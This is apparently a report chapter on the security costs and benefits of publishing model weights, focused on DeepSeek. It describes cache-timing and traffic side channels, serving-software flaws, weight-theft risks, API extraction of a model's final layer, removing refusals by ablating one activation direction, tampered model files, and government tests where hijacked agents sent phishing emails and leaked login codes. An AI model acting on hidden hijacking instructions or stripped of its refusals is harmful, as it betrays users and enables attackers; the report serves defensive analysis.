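In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 providers shared prompt caches between accounts (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of thousands of random letters from one account, then a prompt beginning with the same letters from another. They compared the second prompt's time to first token with that of completely new text. Nobody else would have sent those letters, so if the matching prompt was consistently faster, the two accounts had to be sharing a cache. They made 250 measurements of each kind and used a very strict statistical test.

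Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure were among the seven, but only for models that turn text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared a cache only within each customer's organisation. After the researchers warned the companies, at least five made changes, such as separating customers' caches.

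The other five providers with a shared cache were all running Meta's open Llama models. Five of the nine providers tested with Llama had this problem, compared with none of the eight tested with other chat models. The sample is too small to say why. One possible reason is that companies selling the same open model compete mainly on price and speed, and a shared cache helps with both. The shared caches put customers of these third-party hosts at risk, not Meta's own customers. Gu and colleagues detected no caching at DeepSeek, Mistral or Cohere, developers that hosted models they had also published. DeepSeek had already announced a caching feature by then, so the test may have missed it.

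The leak is also limited. The attacker has to guess the beginning of the other person's text exactly, and learns only that someone sent it, not who. A single measurement is unreliable because network delays also affect the timing. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because the first test puts the text in the cache and can itself make the next reply fast. The attack is most plausible for largely predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown name near the start.

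An attacker can't learn from the weights what other users have typed. With a private copy, they could practise telling fast replies from slow ones, and they could study public serving software to learn how the cache matches text. But neither is essential, since Gu and colleagues found shared caches at closed services without them. In one respect a closed developer has more to lose, because timing can expose design details that publishing the model would already have revealed. From the pattern of fast replies, the researchers worked out an undisclosed feature of the design of OpenAI's search model.

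The remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. This probably reduces cache reuse only slightly, since most repeated text is likely to come from the same person's conversation or documents.

Someone who can watch a user's internet connection, such as an internet provider, may be able to infer the topic of an encrypted chat. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets reflect the lengths of the words and the speed of the model. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise a conversation's topic from these patterns alone. They tested 28 models from major providers, and the method worked on most of them.

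They also considered an eavesdropper looking for conversations about one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, among 10,000 times as many unrelated ones. For many models, every conversation the program flagged was about the topic, although it found only 5–20% of the conversations that were. A government could use such a program to identify some of the people asking about a banned subject.

This attack works the same way on open and closed models. The eavesdropper needs examples of traffic on the chosen topic and can collect them as an ordinary customer of the service. With a downloaded model, they could generate sample answers without an account, but the timing would reflect their own machine. They would still need to record the real service to learn how it divides answers into packets, so published weights save them some queries at most.

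McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Sending tokens in groups also helps a service that runs public software, because it hides the small changes in speed that Wang and colleagues' attackers use to estimate how full the memory is.

### Flaws in shared serving software

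A flaw in the serving software can do far more harm than slowing the service or revealing a conversation's topic, because it may let an attacker take over the machines. The attacker could then read users' conversations as they arrive. They could also steal the weights, which would seriously harm a closed developer but not one that has already published them.

In 2024, Oligo Security found a flaw of this kind in Meta's software for running its Llama models. Large models run on several machines that exchange messages, and Meta's program unpacked these messages with pickle, a standard Python tool. A pickle message can contain instructions that run during unpacking, and Meta's program did not check who had sent the messages. Anyone who could reach the connection could run their own code on the server. Meta quickly switched to a format that holds only data, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*.

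Oligo then found the same mistake in other serving programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and described it publicly in November 2025.

The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of ten, and Cyber Security News gives 9.8. The practical risk depends largely on whether an attacker can reach the connection. It is meant to carry messages between a service's own machines, so a well-run service keeps it off the public internet. But operators make mistakes, as DeepSeek did when it left a database open.

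Publishing the weights didn't create this flaw, and a closed developer using the same programs would have had it too. But flaws like this are easier to exploit when both the weights and the program are public, because attackers can run their own copy and practise until the attack works, without causing errors in the developer's logs. The attack may still fail on the real service if the developer runs a modified version.

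DeepSeek has gone further than most developers by publishing parts of its own infrastructure. FlashMLA and DeepGEMM carry out some of the heaviest calculations, DeepEP moves data between chips, EPLB spreads the work among them, and 3FS is a file system. Most of this code runs behind the login and the filter layer, so outsiders can't normally send it commands. The greater risk is probably that someone finds an unusual input that crashes one of these components and sends it through the ordinary chat page. Having the code would make such an input much easier to find.

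### Is it safer to keep serving code secret?

ShadowMQ supports both sides of the argument. Oligo could compare the programs because their code was public, and the maintainers could then fix the flaw. If a company had copied the same lines into a private program, outsiders would have had little chance of warning it, and the flaw would have stayed until an employee or an attacker found it.

However, Meta's public fix also showed attackers what to look for. Oligo used it to find other vulnerable programs, and a criminal could have done the same. Cyber Security News listed SGLang's fix as incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, another serving program, as unpatched, which left anyone running them with a publicly known weakness.

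Keeping the software that runs the model secret would slow attackers down, but a developer that publishes weights can't hide much of it because the most popular programs are public regardless. The developer can still hide which version it runs, how it has configured the software and which addresses its machines use. Hiding those details barely hinders outside researchers, who can find most bugs in the public code.

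For the hosted service, how quickly the developer fixes flaws matters more than whether the code is public. A published fix reveals the flaw to everyone, so the developer has to install the fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. This is easiest if the service runs the public version with few changes. If the developer has changed the code heavily, its engineers may have to rewrite each fix before installing it, while attackers can still read much of the code the service runs.

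## What work does an open release take off the developer?

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to keep them secret, and has little reason to stop rivals from copying the model through the API. Other companies can serve customers the developer doesn't have enough chips for, and researchers can test the model without asking for access. But the developer still has to keep its own service running. In autumn 2026, about 30 companies offered one of DeepSeek's models, yet DeepSeek had repeated outages that only its own staff could repair.

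### Demand that goes to other hosts

*DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), a report from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, found that five months after R1's release, use of R1 and V3 on third-party hosts had grown nearly twentyfold. DeepSeek's own share of the models' use fell every month. The number of visits to its website also fell, while other leading AI companies gained users.

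The figures for hosts come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts. They leave out everyone who used DeepSeek's app or bought access from DeepSeek directly. OpenRouter's customers can also change hosts more easily than most, so the shift among all DeepSeek users was probably smaller.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the shift to the quality of DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek cut its costs by batching a very large number of requests on each chip, which made every customer wait longer. Microsoft's Azure charged two and a half times as much for R1, but its answers started 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek also limited the model to 64,000 tokens at a time, which is too few for work on a large codebase. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, allowed more than two and a half times as many at the same price.

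The analysts think DeepSeek chose this because it wanted to use as few chips as possible on customers and keep the rest for research. US export controls had made chips harder to get. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the people DeepSeek turned away or kept waiting. The analysts are inferring DeepSeek's motives from outside, but their explanation fits DeepSeek's own account of moving machines from its service to research at night.

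Any company with enough chips can host a DeepSeek model without asking permission, whereas a closed developer that runs short of chips has to find more itself. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, whose Claude 4 Sonnet became 40% slower in the weeks after its launch as the company packed more requests onto its machines. Anthropic turned to Amazon and Google for more computing power. Closed developers can also let a partner host their models, as OpenAI does with Microsoft, but they have to negotiate with each partner and trust it with the weights.

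### How quickly other hosts can help

Other hosts can meet demand for a new model only once their serving software supports it. LMSYS announced in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) that SGLang could run V4 on the day of its release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, confirmed that both SGLang and vLLM worked on Nvidia chips from the start.

Owners of other chips had to wait. On AMD's MI355X, V4 Pro at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, far slower than most people read. AMD's engineers made it more than a hundred times faster within 26 days. Software for Nvidia's chips also improved, and by early June vLLM produced nearly 500,000 tokens a second on B200 chips for each megawatt of power, up from 300,000 at launch. This work allowed other hosts to meet more of the demand, and DeepSeek did not have to pay for it.

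Commercial hosts began offering DeepSeek's V4 Pro within days of its release. Together AI (2026) announced on 29 April that it was offering the model, less than a week after the release. DeepInfra (2026) offered the August version five days after DeepSeek shipped it. DeepSeek also released the weights of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, at launch in September (Franzen, 2026). By 8 October, ModelIndex.ai (2026) listed 31 providers for it.

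These hosts don't attract all of the developer's customers equally. One of them, Morph, charged less than DeepSeek's off-peak launch price for new input and for output. But it charged $0.01 per million tokens for cached input, while DeepSeek charged $0.003 off-peak and $0.006 at peak times. AI agents reread the same files and instructions repeatedly, so most of their input may come from the cache. DeepSeek's prices therefore give some of its heaviest users a reason to stay.

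New versions also bring demand back to the developer. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter customers put 33.6 trillion tokens through the update in the week ending 25 October, more than through any other model. That averages 4.8 trillion tokens a day, about six times what DeepSeek's whole service handled on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) describes the update as served by DeepSeek, so much of this load probably fell on DeepSeek's own machines.

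### The outage of 15 October 2026

DeepSeek's chat service and API failed at 8:11 Beijing time on a Thursday and did not fully recover until 13:04. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage, One of Its Worst* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had identified the cause by 9:06, so the repair took up most of the outage.

DeepSeek has not publicly explained the cause of the outage. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026), the company apologized and promised to remove "single-point dependencies", parts whose failure can stop the whole service. This suggests a weakness in the system's design, though some analysts suspected a shortage of computing power, which could have made the failure worse.

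Other outsiders guessed differently. In 中新经纬's *崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？* (2026), an employee of another AI company said the fault might lie in the software that distributes requests among groups of machines, possibly at a cloud company working with DeepSeek. Another technician suspected overload or a configuration mistake. Liu Xingliang, who heads a Chinese internet research institute, said there was too little information to tell whether anyone had attacked the service, and warned against treating the length of the outage as a clue.

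The length of the outage has ordinary explanations. 母 (2026), in *DeepSeek宕机5小时*, quotes the analyst Tian Feng on why a large AI service is slow to restart. Staff have to reload the weights, warm up the system and let traffic back in gradually. If the cache has been lost, the chips must redo work they would normally skip, just as customers return. Users who keep pressing "retry" add to the load. An executive at a cloud company also blamed DeepSeek's operations, saying that a mature service needs staged updates, traffic controls and ways to undo a change.

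Because the weights were open, companies that already had an account with another host could keep using V4.1 Flash there during the outage. This may also have helped DeepSeek slightly, because customers who had switched were not sending repeated requests to its failing servers. But switching takes preparation. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek突发大面积宕机，暴露企业将业务命脉托管大模型API的风险* (2026) advises companies to connect to two or three APIs in advance, with software that can switch between them. People who used DeepSeek's app could open another chatbot, but their past conversations stayed on DeepSeek's servers.

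DeepSeek bore the cost of the failure. It gave API customers credit equal to everything they had spent from 8 to 14 October. Customers posted credits ranging from a few Chinese cents to more than 1,000 yuan ($149). The outage also covered the whole morning peak period, when DeepSeek charges higher prices.

More disruptions followed. 中国新闻周刊's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026) counted eight incidents on DeepSeek's status page between 2 October and 3 November. From August to October, the V4 Pro API was available 99.74% of the time, or nearly six hours of downtime. The magazine partly blames rising demand, citing an 801% weekly increase in the use of V4.1 Flash. But V4.1 Flash launched on 17 October and was available for only two days of the week used for comparison, so the figure greatly exaggerates the growth.

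On 7 November the chat service and two APIs were partly unavailable again, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026). Later incidents were much shorter. IsAIDownNow recorded three minutes of poor API performance in *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) and a 14-minute failure in *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026). DeepSeek did not blame attackers for any of these incidents in its public notices.

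Third-party hosts therefore reduce the number of customers DeepSeek has to serve, and they let prepared customers keep working when its service fails. Its engineers still have to run a reliable service for everyone who remains. Tian similarly said that openness had given DeepSeek a technical backup but no backup for trust.

### Guarding the weights

A developer that keeps its weights closed has to stop anyone from copying them, even though its own servers use them all day. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They also set out five levels of security, from a first that should stop amateurs to a fifth that should stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. They thought the fifth level would take years to reach and require government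 help.

To protect the weights, they recommend that the developer keep them on as few systems as possible, give few employees access, and make sure the programs that use the weights cannot simply output them. They also recommend watching for disloyal staff and paying outside experts to try to steal the weights.

The large size of the weight files makes them harder to steal. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security with its Claude Opus 4 model, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. A chatbot's answers are tiny compared with the weights, so such a limit need not affect customers. At ten megabits a second, a thief would need about two weeks to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which gives the staff time to notice.

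Developers don't need to protect weights that anyone can download. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that sign promise to protect the weights of their most powerful models only until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The code also exempts a model from this protection if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so one company's open release can reduce the duties of competitors that keep their weights private.

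An open release removes less security work than it first seems to, because most developers that publish one model are already training the next and still need somewhere secure to keep unpublished weights, even if they have fewer models to protect. DeepSeek's December policy lets it withhold a model's weights, but withholding them is useful only if nobody has already stolen them. Alibaba also has to protect Qwen4-Max for as long as it keeps the model closed.

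The developer also has to protect users' conversations and API keys, which often pass through the same machines as the weights and need many of the same security measures. DeepSeek exposed this kind of information in 2025 through a database it had left open. Publishing the weights probably helps most with the choice of machines, because the developer can run the model on rented chips without worrying that their owner will copy the weights. It still has to trust the owner with customers' data.

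After publication, the developer must also protect the official files from tampering. An attacker who took over the developer's account on a download site could replace the weights with an altered version, and many hosts might install it. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing a signed cryptographic hash. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the signature lets others confirm where the hash came from. The many existing copies also help, because anyone can compare a suspicious file with one downloaded earlier.

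### Copying through the API

A rival can benefit from a closed model without stealing its weights, by distilling it through the API. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Such copying is hard to detect because each question can look like ordinary use. The developer has to search for patterns across many accounts, such as large numbers of similar requests or payments from the same source. The accounts may mix their questions with those of real customers. Anthropic responded by training classifiers to spot the patterns, sharing information with other companies and checking new accounts more strictly. Each measure takes staff time, and strict checks can turn away honest customers.

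Closed developers make this effort because distillation can give a rival some of a model's abilities for much less than the original cost. But a rival of DeepSeek can download R1 or V4 and generate as many answers as its own chips allow, or skip distillation and train the downloaded model further. DeepSeek explicitly allowed customers to use R1's answers to train other models, and published six small models that it had distilled from R1. It would gain almost nothing from looking for people who distill its models through the API.

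Publication also ends a less familiar worry. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that an API can leak some of the weights directly. At the last step of its calculation, a language model has a list of *h* internal numbers, and it multiplies them by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × internal numbers

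The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand. Every list of scores is a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*, so the scores can't vary freely. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting how many are independent, and then work out *W* itself, apart from a change of coordinates.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovers a model's final layer, which produces its token scores, by querying its API. The attack worked on two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features it relied on. A developer that has published its model's weights can offer customers detailed token scores without this concern, since the final layer is already public.

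Some monitoring remains useful. Moonshot had something to protect during the twelve days before it published K3.1 Pro's weights, though a rival would have gained at most a short head start. Alibaba has as much reason to look for distillation of Qwen4-Max as Anthropic has to look for distillation of its own models. Every developer also has to stop people from collecting huge numbers of answers through free accounts, because this takes up computing capacity whether or not the weights are public.

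A developer that publishes a model avoids the work of protecting it but gives up the commercial advantage of keeping it closed. Anthropic spends money on detection to preserve its lead. DeepSeek saves that money, but any competitor can use its best published model on the day it appears. This loss affects the developer's business more than its security, which explains why some companies publish their smaller models and keep the flagship closed.

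### Testing by outsiders

The white-box access that helps attackers also helps researchers find and report flaws. A closed developer can offer researchers special access, but it has to choose them, draw up agreements and build the tools. With open weights, researchers the developer doesn't know can start work on the day of release.

Some discoveries require access to a model's internals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the internal activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one consistent difference, which they treated as a direction. Removing that direction from the model's calculations stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

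A researcher with only API access could not have found this result, which shows developers how shallow their safety training can be. But it also gives anyone with a copy of the weights a way to remove the model's refusals using few resources. The hosted service is less exposed because its customers can't change the model's internal calculations.

Local copies also help researchers distinguish the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. About 19% of its code ordinarily had serious flaws, but this rose to 27% when the request said that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause, which would have been much harder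 through the API alone.

Other outsiders find faults in the software that runs the model. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, was written as if part of the model handled 4,096 numbers at a time, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed a check that would have reported the mismatch, so for more than a week the program corrupted the model's calculations without crashing. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found the problem while measuring the model's speed and wrote a correction, which Nvidia adopted. This saved work for every host that used the program, though it is unclear whether DeepSeek was one of them.

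These reports improve the hosted service only if the developer acts on them. Meta fixed its Llama software soon after Oligo's report, but DeepSeek left its API open to a jailbreak that had been public since V3.2.

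## What work do copies run by other people create for the developer?

People tend to blame the developer when a copy of its model goes wrong, even if someone else is running it. Moonshot built a testing tool after users mistook other hosts' errors for faults in its model. DeepSeek's models did badly in US government security tests that did not use DeepSeek's hosted service. A developer also can't see what attackers do with downloaded copies, although in the best-documented case the attacker used DeepSeek's own API.

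### Fake packages and altered files

On 29 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's app topped the App Store, someone uploaded two packages called deepseeek and deepseekai to the Python Package Index, a public library of code. Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* reports that they targeted programmers who wanted to connect their software to DeepSeek. When a user ran either package, it sent the attacker details about the computer, along with its environment variables, which are settings that often contain API keys and database passwords.

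Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, reported the packages, and the library's administrators deleted both within 50 minutes of the first upload. By then they had been downloaded 222 times. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because at least 18 downloads came from a program that automatically copies the library, and the malicious code ran only if the user typed a particular command.

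Fake websites were far more numerous. XLab counted 2,650 domains imitating DeepSeek's between December 2024 and early February 2025. Neither trick depended on the weights, so criminals could use both against any famous closed service. But an open developer can't tell users, as a closed one can, that every unofficial download of its model is fake. Many are legitimate copies that volunteers have compressed to fit smaller computers or trained for new purposes.

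Some older model formats use pickle, the Python tool behind the ShadowMQ flaws, so an altered file can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models with such malicious code on Hugging Face. The attacker had packed the files in an unusual way, and the site's scanner had missed it.

People can also alter a model's weights before redistributing it. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while leaving its other answers largely unchanged. The company then uploaded the model under a name one letter different from that of its original developer, EleutherAI.

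A safe file format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their labels, prevents the first kind of attack but not the second. A signed hash helps with both, but it can't verify a compressed or retrained version, because that version's numbers differ from the original's. Anyone who downloads such a version has to trust the person who made it.

Even accurate model names can mislead users. DeepSeek built its six small distilled models from Qwen and Llama models but gave them names beginning with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill". Someone who runs the smallest on a laptop may think they have tried R1 and judge DeepSeek's service by the result.

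### The same model on different hosts

A third-party host's users may get worse results than the developer's own customers, even when the host starts from the correct weights. Moonshot noticed this with Kimi K2, a model meant for agents. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are short structured messages that tell another program what to do. If the model leaves out a required field, that program may reject the message.

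Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's API. It first measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests:

agreement = 2B / (2B + H + M)

B is the number of requests on which both the host's copy and Moonshot's call a tool, H the number on which only the host's does, and M the number on which only Moonshot's does. Because the model's output is partly random, repeated runs of Moonshot's own API agreed 84% of the time on average, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80% for this version of the model. The second measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format.

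The table gives some of the results for the K2-0905 version in November 2025.

| Host | Agreement with Moonshot's API | Tool calls made | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together AI | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Together AI's copy called tools at about the right times but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of calls. If such errors were independent, a task with five calls would have a 19% chance of avoiding them. Nebius's copy called tools about half as often as Moonshot's. The gaps were smaller for K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the model. Between 83% and 100% of each host's calls to it were valid.

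Some of the difference comes from corrections that Moonshot makes outside the model. Its API renames the labels on earlier tool calls to match K2's format before passing them to the model. A host that doesn't know this may pass on labels that cause the model to make errors. Moonshot also advises hosts to use guided encoding, which stops the serving software from picking a token that would break the required format. In the same test, the standard serving software scored close to the weakest hosts for valid calls, with vLLM at 76% and SGLang at 73%. Several hosts may therefore have been running that software without these corrections.

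The release itself also needed fixes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes debugging K2 on vLLM, recommends using a copy with a newer chat template, the file that defines how the software formats a conversation for the model.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the service it uses as the standard. The agreement score measures similarity to that service, not quality. Moonshot has published half of the test requests, so others can check part of its work.

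*Model Equality Testing* (2024), an academic paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, found a similar problem with Meta's models. The researchers collected many answers to the same prompts from commercial hosts and from the published weights of four Llama models, then tested whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model. The answers differed detectably for 11 of the 31 combinations of host and model. A host might have compressed the model to save memory, changed its settings or made a mistake. The test doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the answers were worse.

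Tracing these differences takes staff time. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many early complaints about K2 Thinking came from people using the wrong settings for how randomly the software picks tokens. Moonshot fixed those settings on its own API, but then found widespread differences between its API and other hosts. It now has six tests, including long maths problems that reveal cache faults and damage from compression. A full run took about 15 hours on 16 Nvidia chips. Moonshot also works with the makers of serving software to fix the causes, and promises a public ranking of hosts.

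Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models so they can test them for faults before the public release. If that access includes the weights, more companies have to keep them secret until then, and the delay between hosting a model and publishing its weights gives less protection.

These tests don't check how a host handles dangerous requests. A host can score perfectly and still run the model without a filter.

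### What the developer no longer sees

Under its privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek can collect prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP addresses, device identifiers and payment records from people who use its hosted service. These records can help staff find related accounts when they ban someone.

A downloaded copy sends no usage logs back to the developer. If police or journalists ask DeepSeek about an attack in which someone used its model, its staff may be unable to tell whether the attacker used the hosted service. They also can't learn from attacks on private copies, so attackers may become well practised in a new technique before it first appears in the developer's logs.

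Third-party hosts are an intermediate case. They can keep logs and ban customers, but they decide how closely to monitor use and whether to tell the developer what they find.

### Which copies do attackers use?

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained an unusually complete record of one attacker using DeepSeek. It published its findings on 30 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agent accidentally put the attacker's entire working folder on the internet, including configuration files that showed how the attacker reached each model.

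The attacker used DeepSeek's official API, not a downloaded copy. In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for servers with known flaws, downloaded other people's attack code and tried to use it. When its first target was unsuitable, it chose another program with more than 25,000 installations visible in China. It checked the software version on about 40 servers and found three that were out of date, but it couldn't break into them because they required a login. The agent didn't fully compromise any of its targets. The attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers.

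The attacker contacted DeepSeek's API directly, so DeepSeek could see the requests. The attacker used a go-between to reach the American coding tools Claude Code and Codex, which Unit 42 interprets as an attempt to make that activity harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar action by DeepSeek.

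The attacker did not need the published weights for this attack, but publishing them would have made a ban less effective. If DeepSeek had closed the account, the attacker could have moved to a third-party host and continued with the same model.

In a larger set of cases from August 2026, it is harder to tell how the attackers used DeepSeek. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. The firm had scripts and logs showing hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

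The article doesn't specify whether these groups used DeepSeek's service or ran their own copies. TeamT5 says the model is popular partly because it is cheap to run and can be customised, which would suit private copies. But TeamT5 also cites its weak safeguards, which attract people to a hosted service too. The researchers couldn't always identify the model, and it's unclear how much of the increase in attacks AI caused.

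The same article describes hackers misusing closed models. A company that sells hacking tools used ChatGPT to help build software for decrypting a victim's Signal messages. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer running a security test to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese company's network. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent either case, but it left OpenAI and Anthropic with accounts they could investigate.

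The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a wider problem in November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which provide unauthorised access to hosted models. The open models could be running on the attackers' machines, on a third-party host or on the developer's own service. The statement, as Martin reports it, doesn't distinguish between these or mention DeepSeek.

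In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that most cyber threat groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. It also judged that capable open releases would probably make it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence.

These accounts show that attackers use open models, but only Unit 42's account establishes how an attacker accessed one. Private copies are probably underrepresented in the evidence, because they leave no records with a provider. The size of the largest models may keep some attackers on hosted services for now. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

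### What did the US government test?

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

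CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

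Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' APIs. This can't be true of every model in the comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never published the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. A later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes its method more fully. CAISI ran Chinese open models from downloaded weights on its own servers but used APIs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the security tests, it left the American developers' extra safeguards on. It also warned that tests of the Chinese developers' APIs might give different results, especially for security.

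If CAISI did the same in 2025, its jailbreak test compared DeepSeek's model without a filter to American models with one. That comparison fairly measures the risk to a company running its own copy, but not the risk of DeepSeek's hosted service, where a filter may block some answers. The hosted service might have done badly too, given how easily FAR.AI later jailbroke V4-Pro through the official API.

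The missing filter matters less for hijacking, because DeepSeek's filter checks for dangerous subjects and a hijacked agent may do something that looks ordinary, such as forwarding an email. To fix this weakness in every new copy, DeepSeek would have to train the model to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads.

Another open developer seems to have made progress against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also resisted longer than other open models when an automated system developed attacks specifically for it, though not as long as closed American models. So a model with published weights isn't necessarily easy to hijack.

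The 2025 evaluation also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's role includes advancing American leadership in AI. But the evaluation's jailbreak result is consistent with DeepSeek's own figures for R1 without the filter, so politics alone can't explain it.

A better filter on DeepSeek's API would not have improved its score, because the evaluators downloaded the weights. As long as evaluators do this, the developer can change their published results only by improving the model itself, and customers of the hosted service may assume those results apply to the service.

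### Bans on the app

Governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 mainly because of how the company handled data, not because it published weights. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among those that had blocked or banned it, at least on government devices. In the US, NASA and the Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek.

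DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies. The records DeepSeek can use to investigate abuse therefore also give foreign governments a reason to avoid its service. A ministry that runs a copy on its own servers doesn't have this problem, because its conversations stay there.

Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure cloud service in January 2025, but in May its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that it didn't allow employees to use DeepSeek's app. Published weights let organisations like Microsoft use the model without trusting the developer with their data, although the developer loses them as customers.

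CSIS also warns that anyone can download the model's weights and change its safeguards. Banning the app doesn't prevent this, and moving the model to an American host doesn't remove its vulnerability to hijacking, which is in the weights.

### Who is responsible for a copy?

There is a good argument that responsibility lies with whoever deploys the model. The deployer chooses the settings, decides which email accounts or files an agent can reach, and holds the logs. When a third party hosts the model, only that host can ban an abusive customer. DeepSeek has no practical way to supervise every company that runs its models.

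DeepSeek's licence requires little of deployers. It is the MIT licence, which requires anyone who redistributes the files to keep the copyright notice, and disclaims liability for what happens when people use them. The original V3 licence was stricter. It prohibited a list of uses, including any military use, and required deployers to impose the same restrictions on their own users. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence a few weeks after V3.

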